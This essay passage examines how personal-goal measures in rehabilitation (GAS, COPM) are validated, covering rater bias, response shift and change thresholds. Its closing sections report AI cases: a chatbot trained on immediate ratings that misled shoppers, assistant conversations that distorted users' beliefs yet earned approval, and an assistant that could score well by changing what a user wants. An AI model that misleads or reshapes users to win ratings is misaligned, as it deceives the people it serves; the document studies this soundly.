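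Awareness can also vary with the activity. Among 127 stroke survivors living in the community, people's reports of their physical functioning were related to how far they could walk in two minutes, but their reports of their cognitive functioning were not significantly related to their cognitive test results. What Marta says may be good evidence of how well she walks but much weaker evidence of whether she remembers her tablets.

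Relatives make errors too, and no simple correction would remove them because the errors don't all go in the same direction. The parents in Krajenbrink's study were the most positive about the goal they had coached. But among 42 children with difficulties in everyday activities, parents and teachers rated the children's abilities lower than the children did.

In dementia research, relatives often have more say than the person with the condition. Budgett, Sommerlad and colleagues (2023), in *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers*, found 19 studies that used goal attainment scaling alone. Staff set goals mainly with carers in ten of them and mainly with people with dementia in two. In another, two geriatricians and a nurse set the goals on behalf of care home residents. Researchers can ask people with dementia directly, at least in some cases,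 since two trials of cognitive rehabilitation used the COPM only with them.

Budgett and colleagues found that only one randomized trial had tested whether raters agreed. In that trial, a researcher who read transcripts of the goal interviews gave the same ratings as the original interviewer 95.7% of the time. Both based their ratings on what people said in the same interviews, so their agreement can't show whether what people said was accurate.

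A relative may also be rating their own life. In the trial by Yilmaz and colleagues, some goals could be about the carer's well-being if this affected the person with dementia, but at least one goal had to be directly about that person. A carer who wants an unbroken night's sleep is the best judge of whether she got it, but she may be less sure whether her husband is happy about now going to bed at eight. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify how well the goals reflected the wishes of people who lacked the capacity to express them.

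### Which question to ask whom

Marta should judge whether the result is good enough. If she walks the 300 metres and says it wasn't worth the pain, an assessor can't prove her wrong by measuring the route. But she can be wrong about the distance, and anyone who has measured the route can correct her.

Her therapist can best say whether she reached the level as the two of them understood it when they wrote it down, which they need to know to decide what to work on next. But the therapist's rating is weak evidence that the therapy works, even if the therapist is honest, because outsiders can't tell how much the therapist's hopes affected the score. An AI assistant's own report that it has booked what Ana wanted has the same weakness.

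Marta's daughter can report what happens when no professional is around, if she has seen it. "Did your mother walk to the shop this week?" is a better question for her than "Is your mother satisfied with her walking?" When Marta can't answer for herself, her daughter's opinion about her satisfaction may be the best available, but it should be recorded as the daughter's opinion.

An independent assessor can judge whether treated patients did better than untreated ones if the evidence doesn't come from people who know who was treated. A video or a staged task can provide such evidence, but only for some goals. Krajenbrink and colleagues had film of the home-practised goal for only 12 of their 18 children, and a goal such as feeling less anxious in a crowd would be even harder to film.

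Averaging these ratings into one score would be a mistake. Suppose the therapist gives Marta +1 for walking, the assessor agrees, and Marta's satisfaction hasn't changed. An average would make this look like a modest success. More likely, the scale measured distance and Marta minds having to use a walking frame, which her therapist could find out by asking her about the disagreement.

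## How can a measure be validated when everyone has a different one?

Suppose Marta, her therapist and an independent assessor all agree that she reached +1 for walking. The score may still not be valid, because they could also agree on the score for a goal that was trivial or had nothing to do with the therapy. Most of the well-established ways to check a questionnaire's validity don't work when each person has a different questionnaire.

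### Why the usual tests fail

The most direct way to test a new measure is to compare it with one that everybody already trusts, as a manufacturer might check a cheap thermometer against a laboratory one. But there is no trusted measure of how much of what Marta wanted has happened.

Researchers can also give hundreds of people the same questions and check whether answers to related questions correlate. If people who have trouble with stairs also tend to have trouble with hills, both questions probably measure mobility. Researchers can't do this with Marta's scale because only she will ever use it.

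Another problem with GAS is that it gives every starting point a preset score, usually −2 or −1, whatever the client's condition, whereas COPM ratings before therapy vary from client to client. *Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure in rare disease trials* therefore treats GAS as having only one real measurement, after the treatment.

This can make GAS look far more responsive than it is. Researchers often express responsiveness as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores. In the trial of specialist care for frail older people that McGarrigle and Rockwood reanalysed, the treated group's average T-score rose from 35.8 to 48.1. The standard deviation at the start was only 1.3, because nearly everyone began at −1 on every goal. The rise was therefore about 9.5 standard deviations, while 0.8 is usually considered a large effect. Dividing by the standard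 deviation at the end, 6.7, gives 1.8.

Gaasterland and colleagues found published effect sizes as high as 9.0. In 2016 they thought the evidence on responsiveness justified tentative optimism. In the 2019 rare-disease paper, Gaasterland and two of the same colleagues concluded that nobody can evaluate the responsiveness of GAS.

### Expert opinion and group comparisons

Researchers have to rely on less direct tests, such as asking experts whether the goals look sensible. The 2016 review by Gaasterland and colleagues includes a trial of treatments for panic disorder with agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to escape from. Therapists rated the relevance of goals for patients they weren't treating, as did independent raters, and both groups' ratings averaged almost 4.7 out of 5. But when different people in the trial chose goals for the same patients, their choices matched only 43%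 or 57% of the time, depending on who chose. Experts can evidently approve of many goals they would not have chosen themselves. Expert review may catch a goal that the treatment couldn't affect, but it can't show that a goal was the one that mattered most to the patient.

Another test is whether GAS scores differ between groups that ought to differ. In a study of 24 people with multiple sclerosis, those who had responded to rehabilitation scored significantly higher than those who had not. This is convincing only if whoever judged the response didn't know how the goals had turned out. A 1978 study of family therapy compared the families whose T-scores had risen most with those whose T-scores had risen least. It used the same T-score changes to form the groups and to compare them, so the large difference it found isn't evidence that the scores are valid.

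### Eighteen studies without a prediction

Most of the evidence on validity consists of correlations with standard measures. Of the 58 articles that Gaasterland and colleagues reviewed, 18 examined construct validity, which is whether scores relate to other scores as they should if the measure works. Fourteen reported significant correlations with relevant measures, three found none, and one was unclear. The table shows six of the 18, by Gordon, Cusick, Yip, Turner-Stokes, De Beurs and Khan.

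| Study | Participants | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1999 | 53 nursing-home residents | Scales of cognition, behaviour, illness, balance and daily functioning | −0.22 to 0.17 |
| Cusick, 2006 | 41 children with cerebral palsy | COPM | No stronger than −0.25 |
| Yip, 1998 | 143 older rehabilitation patients | Change on three scales of daily functioning | 0.41 to 0.45 |
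| Turner-Stokes, 2013 | 456 adults with stiff arms after a stroke | Reduction in stiffness | 0.28 |
| | | Patients' overall judgment of benefit | 0.45 |
| De Beurs, 1993 | 40 patients with agoraphobia | Improvement in agoraphobia | 0.63 |
| | | Depression | 0.32 |
| Khan, 2008 | 24 people with multiple sclerosis | Overall clinical impression | −0.77 |

Khan's correlation is negative, presumably because a low score on that scale means improvement.

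None of the 18 studies had a hypothesis about what the correlations should be, and without one, almost any set of results can look encouraging afterwards. In another study by Turner-Stokes, of 90 people with arm spasticity, three of ten comparisons were significant, but nobody can say whether that is a success without a prediction to compare it with. The criteria that Gaasterland and colleagues applied require specific hypotheses, at least 75% of which must prove correct. Even weak correlations can also be statistically significant in a large study. The family therapy study reported significant correlations as low as 0.12, which means that the two scores shared less than 2% of their variation.

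Some of the strongest correlations, such as Khan's, are with an overall impression of the patient's progress, and whoever formed that impression may have been thinking of the same goals. The agoraphobia study is more convincing. Its GAS scores correlated strongly with improvement in agoraphobia and with a test of which situations patients avoided (0.57), less with depression, and not significantly with the bodily symptoms of anxiety. A valid measure should produce this pattern. However, correlations are easiest to interpret when patients have similar goals, which is also when an individualized measure is least needed. These patients all had the same disorder and probably had similar goals, so a standard questionnaire might have served them nearly as well.

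### What does a low correlation mean?

In Gordon's nursing-home study, GAS scores barely correlated with any of the standard scales, yet they showed more improvement than any of them. These results could mean that the residents improved in ways the scales miss, or that the GAS scores were mostly noise, raised by the optimism of whoever gave them.

The difficulty is that noise lowers a correlation even when two measures reflect exactly the same thing:

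$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{GAS}} \times R_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{GAS}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose the standard test has a reliability of 0.80 and GAS has a reliability of 0.31, as it did when masked assessors checked the scores of therapists in Oxford. Even a perfect true correlation would then produce an observed correlation of only 0.50. If GAS had a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlation would be 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.40 would therefore mean a true correlation of 0.80 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. Researchers also need to know how reliable GAS was in the same patients to tell whether it captures something new.

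The COPM raises the same question. Enemark Larsen and colleagues stated their hypotheses, which makes their Danish study more informative in this respect than the 18 GAS studies. They expected the COPM scores of 109 clients to correlate moderately (0.51 to 0.70) with the Occupational Self-Assessment, the questionnaire with 21 fixed statements. An earlier study had found moderate correlations. Instead, clients' performance scores correlated at 0.20 with how well they said they did the 21 things, and their satisfaction scores correlated at −0.14 with how much they valued those things. The researchers also expected low correlations with health and well-being, and found them.

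They concluded that the COPM measures something different from the questionnaires, and that the results support its validity. But they would also have counted a moderate correlation as support, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the COPM.

The COPM may still be valid, because the predictions that failed were not very good. There is no obvious reason to expect people who value an activity highly to be more satisfied with how they do it. The COPM also covers only activities that the client has named as problems. Someone with one serious problem and someone with twenty might both rate their chosen activities 3 out of 10, even if their scores on a general questionnaire are far apart.

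Gaasterland and colleagues suggest comparing GAS with the COPM, since both concern progress towards personal goals. They thought nobody had tried this, but their table includes Cusick's study of 41 children, which compared the two and found no significant correlation. That is a little worrying but not decisive, because a child can make obvious progress, and so gain points on the COPM, yet still fall short of an ambitious forecast on GAS.

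### Does the 2019 proposal solve the problem?

*Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure in rare disease trials* (Gaasterland et al.) describes how to validate GAS within a randomized trial. Its example is an imaginary drug for mitochondrial disease, a group of rare disorders that can cause muscle weakness, poor coordination and hearing loss. One patient might want to cook more often, and another to watch a whole film in the evening without falling asleep.

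Eighty patients set their goals and are then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. An outside expert rates from 1 to 5 how well the goals and their levels suit the patient and the drug, and an average of about 3.5 counts as adequate. Assessors score the goals on video without knowing who received the drug, and other raters score the same videos to check reliability. The researchers then compare the GAS scores with changes on a balance test and on a general scale for the disease. They predict correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, which would show that GAS reflects the disease but adds information the other two measures miss. Finally, they check whether the drug group has higher GAS scores than the placebo group.

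Stating the range in advance is an improvement, because a correlation near zero would now count against GAS. But a correlation of 0.4 could still mean that GAS captures something beyond balance or that it is a noisy measure of balance. Rating the same video twice doesn't settle this, since it leaves out the errors that arise when two assessors gather their evidence separately. Eighty patients are also too few, because if the observed correlation were 0.4, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.57.

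A sharper test would be to compare each type of goal with a measure of the same thing. In a study of 108 people with Alzheimer's disease, scores for goals about cognition correlated at 0.51 with scores on a standard cognitive test. This works only for goals that match an existing measure, and some goals, such as staying awake through a film, have no standard test. Gaasterland's group therefore expects such evidence to be "very limited and haphazard".

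Comparing the drug with the placebo avoids that problem but creates another. If the drug group does better, the result is evidence both that the drug works and that GAS can detect its effect. If there is no difference, either the drug doesn't work or GAS failed to detect that it does. Researchers could tell which by testing a drug already known to work, but giving some patients a placebo would then be unethical, a problem the paper calls a catch-22.

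It proposes adding GAS to many trials of new drugs and waiting for some of the drugs to prove effective on other measures. This could work in time, especially if researchers also report the trials in which GAS detected no effect. It would work least well for the diseases where GAS is most needed, because they have few patients and no good alternative measure for showing that a drug works.

### Goals that the treatment should not affect

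A trial of a very rare disease may have no comparison group, which makes it hard to tell whether patients improved or observers only hoped they had. *Outcome strategies for clinical trials in Neuropaediatric rare diseases* (Acosta, Aibar and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Carers reported significant improvement in patients who received a placebo, but performance tests showed none.

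One suggested remedy is to add control goals that are unrelated to the treatment. Hope or natural recovery should raise the scores for both kinds of goal. If only the target goals improve, the treatment is a more likely explanation. The raters shouldn't know which goals are the controls, or they may be hopeful only about the target goals.

In *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, Berry, Marceau and Lunn (2023) tried a version of this with 25 women in a residential programme for drug or alcohol problems in Sydney. Thirteen attended 12 sessions of training in memory, planning and self-control, and the other 12 had only the usual programme. Each woman chose two target goals from a menu of 20, such as remembering to bring the things she needed. The examiner then picked other items from the menu at random, such as being on time, and asked how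 often she managed them now and how often she realistically could. The examiner used her answers to build control scales, without telling her that these items were goals too.

An online calculator set the expected level about halfway between the woman's current level and the highest realistic one. A woman who brought a pen and notepad to five of her ten weekly group sessions would have an expected level of eight. Berry and colleagues say that the score therefore doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict, although someone still has to judge what is realistic.

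Everyone started at −2, so a gain of two levels meant reaching the expected level, and a gain of four was the maximum. About five months after the start, the median gain in the trained group was 4 levels for target goals and 2 for control goals. In the untrained group, it was 2.5 for target goals and 3 for control goals, and the difference was not significant.

This is the pattern one would hope to see, but the evidence is weak. Berry and colleagues recruited one group after the other instead of randomizing, and could analyse only 21 of the 25 women. The women reported their own results to the examiner who had helped set the goals. The trained group had also received their target goals during the course and could use them in an exercise.

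The choice of control goals is a more basic problem. They came from the same menu as the target goals, and the training was meant to help with all of them. If it had improved the women's planning and self-control in general, control goals such as punctuality should have improved too. The larger gain on target goals may therefore show that people make more progress on goals they choose and work towards, regardless of the training. The physiotherapy study by Brown and colleagues partly avoided this problem by drawing each control at random from the participant's own goals.

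A good control goal must matter to the person as much as the target goals do and be about as hard to reach, but the treatment must not be able to affect it. If a treatment could help with almost anything, there may be no such goal.

### What randomized trials show

VISTA, the Alzheimer's trial that McGarrigle and Rockwood reanalysed, comes close to the test that Gaasterland's group thought impossible, because it tested galantamine, an approved treatment for the disease. The trial randomly assigned 130 people to galantamine or a placebo for four months, and neither they nor their clinicians knew who was getting which. The clinicians' ratings showed a significant benefit of 4.5 points, while the ratings from patients and carers showed a benefit of 2.5 points, which was not significant.

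That doesn't mean GAS works only when clinicians do the rating. With groups this size, the clinicians' result is compatible with a true difference of about 1 to 8 points and the patients' result with one of −1 to 6, so both are consistent with a benefit of 3 or 4 points. The clinicians also made a separate GAS assessment with its own goals, so the two results may differ because of the goals as well as the raters.

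GAS and the standard measures gave different results in RESILIENT, the trial reported in *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*. The researchers randomly assigned 400 people aged 65 or over to usual care or a home exercise programme that included an activity tracker and weekly sessions with an exercise therapist. All the participants had just had a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The programme did not significantly improve walking distance, health status, chest pain or disability.

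Similar shares of the two groups met or exceeded their personal goal, 80.5% with the programme and 77.6% with usual care. But 52.6% of the programme group exceeded it, compared with 34.2% of the usual-care group, and the programme group's average T-score was 3.6 points higher. Participants set their goals before randomization, so easier goals are an unlikely explanation. However, they rated themselves and knew whether they had been in the programme. The research assistant who helped them with the rating did not know, but that doesn't remove the participants' own bias. Nearly all of the difference was in how many people exceeded their goal rather than only met it, and a little enthusiasm could easily turn one rating into the other.

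More than half of the goals concerned physical activity, yet T-scores were not significantly related to changes in how far people could walk in six minutes. The trial doesn't show whether the ratings were inflated or people had achieved something the walking test doesn't measure. Someone who wanted to walk every day, for example, could succeed without walking any faster.

In the GOAL trial, researchers randomized 15 Australian kidney clinics instead of individual patients, as *A cluster randomized controlled trial (GOAL trial) evaluated a comprehensive geriatric assessment* (2026) describes. Frail older people at some of the clinics received a single geriatric assessment, a broad review of their medical, mental and social needs, in addition to usual care. *Comprehensive geriatric assessment in nephrology and the importance of fidelity* (Holland, Partridge and Dhesi, 2026) reports that the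 240 participants' goal scores after three months were no better with the assessment than without it, and that it did not improve any secondary outcome, such as frailty or quality of life.

The earlier trial of specialist care used the same kind of assessment and found a clear benefit. The GOAL trial's result may differ because its treatment was weaker. It had no planned follow-up visits, and 19% of those who should have had the assessment never did. The goals also differed, since patients in the earlier trial chose from a list of problems that the assessment covers, while those in the GOAL trial could choose anything. Logan, Ludlow and colleagues (2025) report in *Goals of Frail Older People Living With Chronic Kidney Disease* that 224 of the GOAL patients set 408 goals, mostly about walking, health and social life. One person wanted to see their sisters more often and another wanted to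 get a model train set running. An hour with a geriatrician might not help much with either goal, even if the care is good.

### When setting the goal is part of the treatment

To avoid bias, the GOAL researchers didn't tell the geriatricians or kidney specialists what goals the patients had set. The patients also got no help making a structured plan to reach those goals. Holland and colleagues object that the clinicians had to provide person-centred care without knowing what each person wanted. Geriatric assessment is supposed to work partly by using a patient's priorities to plan their care, so hiding the priorities removes part of the treatment. An assistant would have a similar problem if it had to book Ana's usual restaurant without being told which one it was.

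Sharing the goals creates a different problem if only the treated group's clinicians know them, because a better GAS score could then come from the treatment or from the extra attention to those goals. Patients have no reason to care which, but a health service deciding whether to pay for the treatment does, because just asking patients about their goals might be much cheaper. A trial could separate the two effects by also randomizing whether clinicians see the goals, in both the treated and untreated groups.

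Setting a goal may help even if no clinician ever sees it. Everyone in RESILIENT set a goal, identified obstacles and planned how to deal with them before being assigned to a group. This may be one reason 77.6% of the usual-care group succeeded, but easy goals or natural recovery could also explain it, and the trial had no group without goals. Berry and colleagues also suggest that goal setting may have helped their untrained group. Their results don't support this, because the untrained women did no better on the goals they had chosen than on the ones they didn't know they had. But that comparison included only 11 women, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

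If both groups in a randomized trial set goals in the same way, any benefit from setting them should largely cancel out when the groups are compared. When a clinic looks only at its own patients' scores before and after treatment, the change in scores includes any such benefit.

### What regulators accept

In 2016, Gaasterland and colleagues thought that GAS did not yet have enough evidence for regulators to support its use. Their later paper, *Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure in rare disease trials*, adds that regulators are not always so strict. When they approved one drug for adrenal insufficiency, a hormone disorder, they accepted a general well-being questionnaire as a secondary measure although nobody had validated it in people with that disorder. The complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, but it doesn't make GAS more valid.

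The FDA has since become more open to it. In April 2023, the agency published the last of four documents on using patients' experience to evaluate drugs, as Al-Faruque (2023) reported in *FDA issues last guidance in patient-focused drug development series*. The 48-page draft explains how to build trial outcomes from assessments of how patients feel and function, according to CenterWatch's *COA-Based Endpoints Covered in FDA Patient-Focused Drug Development Guidance*.

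George, Chapman and colleagues (2024) say in *A Review of Goal Attainment Scaling Implementation* that the FDA described GAS in the draft as valuable for conditions whose symptoms vary widely between patients, where standard measures can miss meaningful change. They call this an endorsement of personalized outcomes, which seems too strong because the draft also recommends measuring the same set of outcomes in every patient. Several of them work for the GAS company Ardea Outcomes.

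The FDA finalized the third document, on choosing and developing assessments, in October 2025. The following month, *FDA finalizes guidance on patient-focused drug development* (Eglovitch, 2025) described the four-part series as still in development. Such FDA guidance is not binding even when final. A company can therefore propose GAS as the main outcome of a drug trial, but it still has to persuade the agency that the scores are meaningful for the disease being studied.

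## What if the person's standards change between asking and judging?

During therapy, Marta's average COPM rating rose by 2.6 points for performance and 3.8 for satisfaction. To call that a success, her therapist needs to know how large a rise must be to matter to the person giving the ratings. Researchers call this threshold the minimal important change, and their estimates for the COPM range from about one to three points. All of these estimates depend on a 4 meaning the same thing to Marta after therapy as it did before, but her standards may have changed.

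### How large a change matters?

For years the usual threshold for a meaningful change was two points, a figure from the COPM manual. *Examining minimal important change of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, a 2021 study of hospital patients in Tokyo, notes that it is unclear how this figure was calculated and that the manual gives little information about the patients it was based on. *Dance-based avenues to advance nonpharmacologic treatment of chemotherapy effects (DAANCE)*, a 2025 trial protocol, still uses the two-point threshold.

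Most later estimates rely on an anchor, a separate question asked after therapy about how much the person has changed. Researchers then look for the change in COPM scores that goes with an answer such as "a little improved". *Psychometric properties of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure in home-dwelling older adults* (Tuntland, Aaslund and colleagues, 2016) used this method with 225 Norwegians, aged 81 on average, who had up to ten weeks of rehabilitation at home. Those who said they were managing their daily activities a little better had gained an average of 3.0 points for performance and 3.2 for satisfaction. Tuntland and colleagues recommend three points as the cut-off for people like these, though they doubt that any single figure suits every age and diagnosis.

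The average gain among people who felt a little better makes a poor cut-off, because roughly half of them will have gained less. The Tokyo study shows how much the threshold depends on the way it is calculated. Its 97 patients said how much each of their activities had changed after about a month, and the researchers classed 80 as improved and 17 as unchanged. They then used several methods to estimate the threshold from the same answers.

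The method Tuntland and colleagues used gave a cut-off of 2.62 points for performance. The cut-off that best separated improved from unchanged patients was 1.75 points, but it still separated them badly. About two-thirds of the patients who fell below it had said they were better.

The researchers preferred a statistical model that looks for the change $c$ that is equally likely in both groups:

$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{improved})}{P(c \mid \text{unchanged})} = 1$$

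A change larger than this threshold is evidence that the patient improved, and a smaller one is evidence against it. The model overestimates the threshold when more than half of the patients improve, so the researchers adjusted its results downwards, from 2.71 to 2.20 for performance and from 2.79 to 2.06 for satisfaction. The adjusted thresholds are close to the manual's two points. But Ohno, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Estimates of Minimal Important Change and Responsiveness*, applied the same adjusted model to 45 people having rehabilitation at home in Japan and found thresholds little more than half as large.

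| People | Calculation | Performance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian older adults at home, 2016 | Average of those "a little improved" | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Tokyo inpatients, 2021 | Average of those "a little improved" | 2.62 | 2.78 |
| | Best cut-off | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| | Adjusted model | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Japanese clients at home, 2025 | Adjusted model | 1.23 | 1.24 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two Japanese studies, since their 95% confidence intervals for performance don't overlap (1.80 to 2.59 and 0.73 to 1.72). The inpatients had fallen ill recently and many were probably recovering quickly, so perhaps they needed a bigger gain before they noticed one. Marta's gain of 2.6 points for performance meets the threshold for a Tokyo inpatient but not for a Norwegian of her age.

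The anchor may not measure the same thing as the COPM, since somebody can get much better at cooking and still feel just as ill. *Multidisciplinary treatment for functional neurological symptoms* reports that 51 patients gained an average of 3.1 points for performance and 3.9 for satisfaction, but the size of a patient's gain did not significantly predict whether they rated themselves as improved overall. The sample was small and the result was close to significant, so there may be a modest link.

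### Could the change be noise?

A change can matter to someone and still be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in their ratings. When Verkerk and colleagues had two therapists interview the parents of 80 children, the limits of agreement were −2.4 to +2.3 for average performance and −2.3 to +2.6 for average satisfaction. Marta's performance gain of 2.6 points is just outside these limits, and her satisfaction gain of 3.8 is well outside them.

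These limits may be too wide for ordinary use. Each therapist drew up a new list of problems that only partly matched the others, whereas a client in therapy normally rates the same list twice. But therapy lasts weeks or months, so ratings have more time to drift.

Noise is much less of a problem for groups. Limits of about ±2.35 imply a standard deviation of 1.2 for the differences, so the average change for 50 clients would have a margin of error of only

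$$1.96 \times \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.33$$

points. A clinic could therefore detect an average gain of one point even though it couldn't tell which of its clients had really gained.

Averaging only removes errors that go in both directions. In the Tokyo study, the 17 patients who reported no change still raised their performance ratings by 1.4 points on average. With so few patients, this could be chance, or they might have forgotten how bad things were at the start. They might also have been doing no better but judging themselves less harshly. If most patients do that, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

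### When the rating changes and the ability doesn't

Health researchers call this response shift, a change in what people mean by their ratings of themselves. All three of its forms could affect Marta.

A person's standards may change. For example, a patient at first compares her walking with how she walked last year and rates it 4. After a month on a ward, she compares herself with the other patients and rates the same walking 6.

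Her priorities may change. Once her bed is downstairs, she may stop caring about using the stairs. She would still be rating that activity, and the COPM averages would hardly reflect the change because they don't include importance.

Marta's understanding of the activity may also change. "Shopping" might first mean carrying a week's groceries home alone, and later mean choosing the food while her daughter carries the bags. She rated her shopping 2 before therapy and 6 afterwards. If she would now give it only a 3 in the original sense, three of the four points she gained come from the new meaning.

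*Response Shifts in the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* (Ohno, Oi and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shifts in 19 patients at a Japanese rehabilitation hospital. The researchers compared how each patient understood the activities on their list at the first and second assessments. Patients' understanding had shifted for 46 of the 90 activities, and 18 of the 19 patients had at least one shift. The researchers then reminded patients of their earlier understanding of these 46 activities and asked them to rate their current situation again with that in mind. They measured the shift as the difference between the two ratings of the current situation.

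The shift was more than two points for 12 of the 46 activities in performance and for 14 in satisfaction. On each measure, that is about one in seven of all 90 activities, which is a lot for judging whether Marta's shopping has improved. It matters less for her overall score, because a three-point shift in one of five activities moves the average by only 0.6, and shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

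Researchers had previously tended to use the then-test, which asks people after therapy to rate how they were at the start, so that both ratings use their current standards. Marta would have to remember how well she shopped two months ago. She might misremember, or she might reason that she must have been worse before so much therapy.

Re-rating the present avoids most of this, because Marta knows how she shops now and only needs reminding of what she used to mean by shopping. But the reminder may bring back her old definition without bringing back her old standard for a 6. People who have just learned that their view has changed may also feel they should give a different number. And because the patients re-rated only the activities that had shifted, we can't tell how much a second rating would have differed anyway.

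It may be easier to prevent some shifts than to correct them. In the Tokyo study, therapists wrote down who does each activity, when, where, why and how, and showed patients this description before they rated the activities again. "Shopping" might become "I walk to the corner shop on Tuesdays and carry home enough for two dinners, so that I don't have to ask my daughter". This should at least ensure that both ratings are of the same activity, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it reduces response shift.

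### Should the earlier or the later standard count?

All these methods treat the shift as an error, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much Marta's abilities have changed. Keeping the earlier standard also prevents scores from rising just because the person has come to expect less. A therapist who convinces Marta that a woman of her age shouldn't expect to carry groceries will get a better satisfaction rating without helping her carry anything. Similarly, an assistant that keeps booking Ana's dinners for half past six, because that is when tables are free, might score better each month as she gets used to eating then.

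But the later standard is often better informed. Marta first rated the activities soon after she arrived on the ward, when she had barely tried most of them. If she has since found that shopping with her daughter is the best part of her week, it would be wrong to record the outing as a failure just because she no longer carries the bags. Her later standard also matters because she is the one who has to live with the result.

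Another reason not to subtract the shift is that it may be part of what therapy is for. Barclay, Mate and colleagues consulted seven experts in rehabilitation, mental health and nursing, and reviewed clients' accounts, to identify parts of treatment that might change a client's perspective. Some people will never recover what they have lost, and if treatment helps them live well anyway, a score that removes the change in outlook leaves out a real benefit.

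Both arguments seem right to me about different cases, and what separates the cases is why the standard changed.

If Marta tried the activity and learned something, her later standard deserves more weight. If she gave up hope, or someone with a stake in the result persuaded her, the earlier standard deserves more. Her therapist can't tell from a rating which happened, but can ask her what changed her mind.

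*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the case for the later standard to AI. It proposes judging a course of events from the preferences a person ends up with, $\theta_T$, and limiting how dissatisfied they may be with it in retrospect. In simplified form, the condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $\tau$ is what happened, $D_{\text{refl}}$ is the person's dissatisfaction when they look back on it, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is how much dissatisfaction is tolerable. The paper acknowledges that choosing a single end point is a value judgment, and that one could instead require approval over a longer period. On its own, the condition also has the weakness of any later standard. An assistant could satisfy it by serving Ana well or by changing what she wants.

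It is safest to record both ratings. Marta's rating against the original description shows whether she can do what she set out to do, while her rating based on her current understanding shows whether she is content with how things are. A large gap between the two is a reason to talk to her before deciding what to work on next.

### Criteria that change as people judge AI output

People who judge the output of language models also change their standards, sometimes within an hour. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine people who build products with language models to write automatic checks for a simple task, where a model picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The participants graded some of the outputs, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and looked for checks that matched their grades.

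Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only discover their criteria by grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when it appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

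The hashtag case looks like learning, since the participant had never had to consider the question. The proper-noun case is more ambiguous, because the participants may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about experts who wrote criteria from their own knowledge, then added others about formatting and readability after seeing some outputs. Their standards may have genuinely drifted, or they may have been reacting to those particular outputs.

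Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle even with more time, because those criteria depend on the outputs people happen to see. Their participants had at most 40 minutes to use the tool, so this is a guess. Their view suggests that a list of requirements Ana writes before she has seen her assistant make bookings will be incomplete, however carefully she writes it.

Judgments can also vary when the criteria stay fixed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in their own fields in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. The participants didn't know it would be repeated.

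Ratings of the repeated idea had an ICC of only 0.59. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. The margin for the COPM is smaller, partly because a COPM score averages several ratings.

Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, and the weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either. But they rated eight qualities the researchers had chosen, so they could not add criteria as Shankar's participants did.

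The repeated idea also gave Zhang and colleagues their only reason to doubt an apparent improvement in their system. Between rounds, they adjusted the system to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea had gone up by more than that, so the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the rise. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small real gain. A developer could run a similar check by occasionally asking Ana to rate an old booking again.

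### Approval now and judgment later

Sometimes a person's standards stay the same and only their information changes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot. Each participant had to ask the chatbot which products met a given requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again.

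One version of the chatbot had learned from ratings that simulated users gave right after a conversation. The other had learned from ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision.

| Chatbot learned from | Rating straight away (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

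The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one of them often misled people about what they were buying. Regret here means that a buyer chose to return the product. Participants wanted 8K resolution throughout, so this is not response shift, and there is no case for preferring the earlier rating. However, the researchers had assigned the requirements and nobody was buying a real television. The outcome is rarely so clear when people judge against their own wants.

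Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might distort people's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

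Some users sent personal messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it. Some of them said, "It wasn't me." The messages may have been well written, but they were not what the users would have said themselves. Neither a completion check nor an immediate rating would have caught this mismatch.

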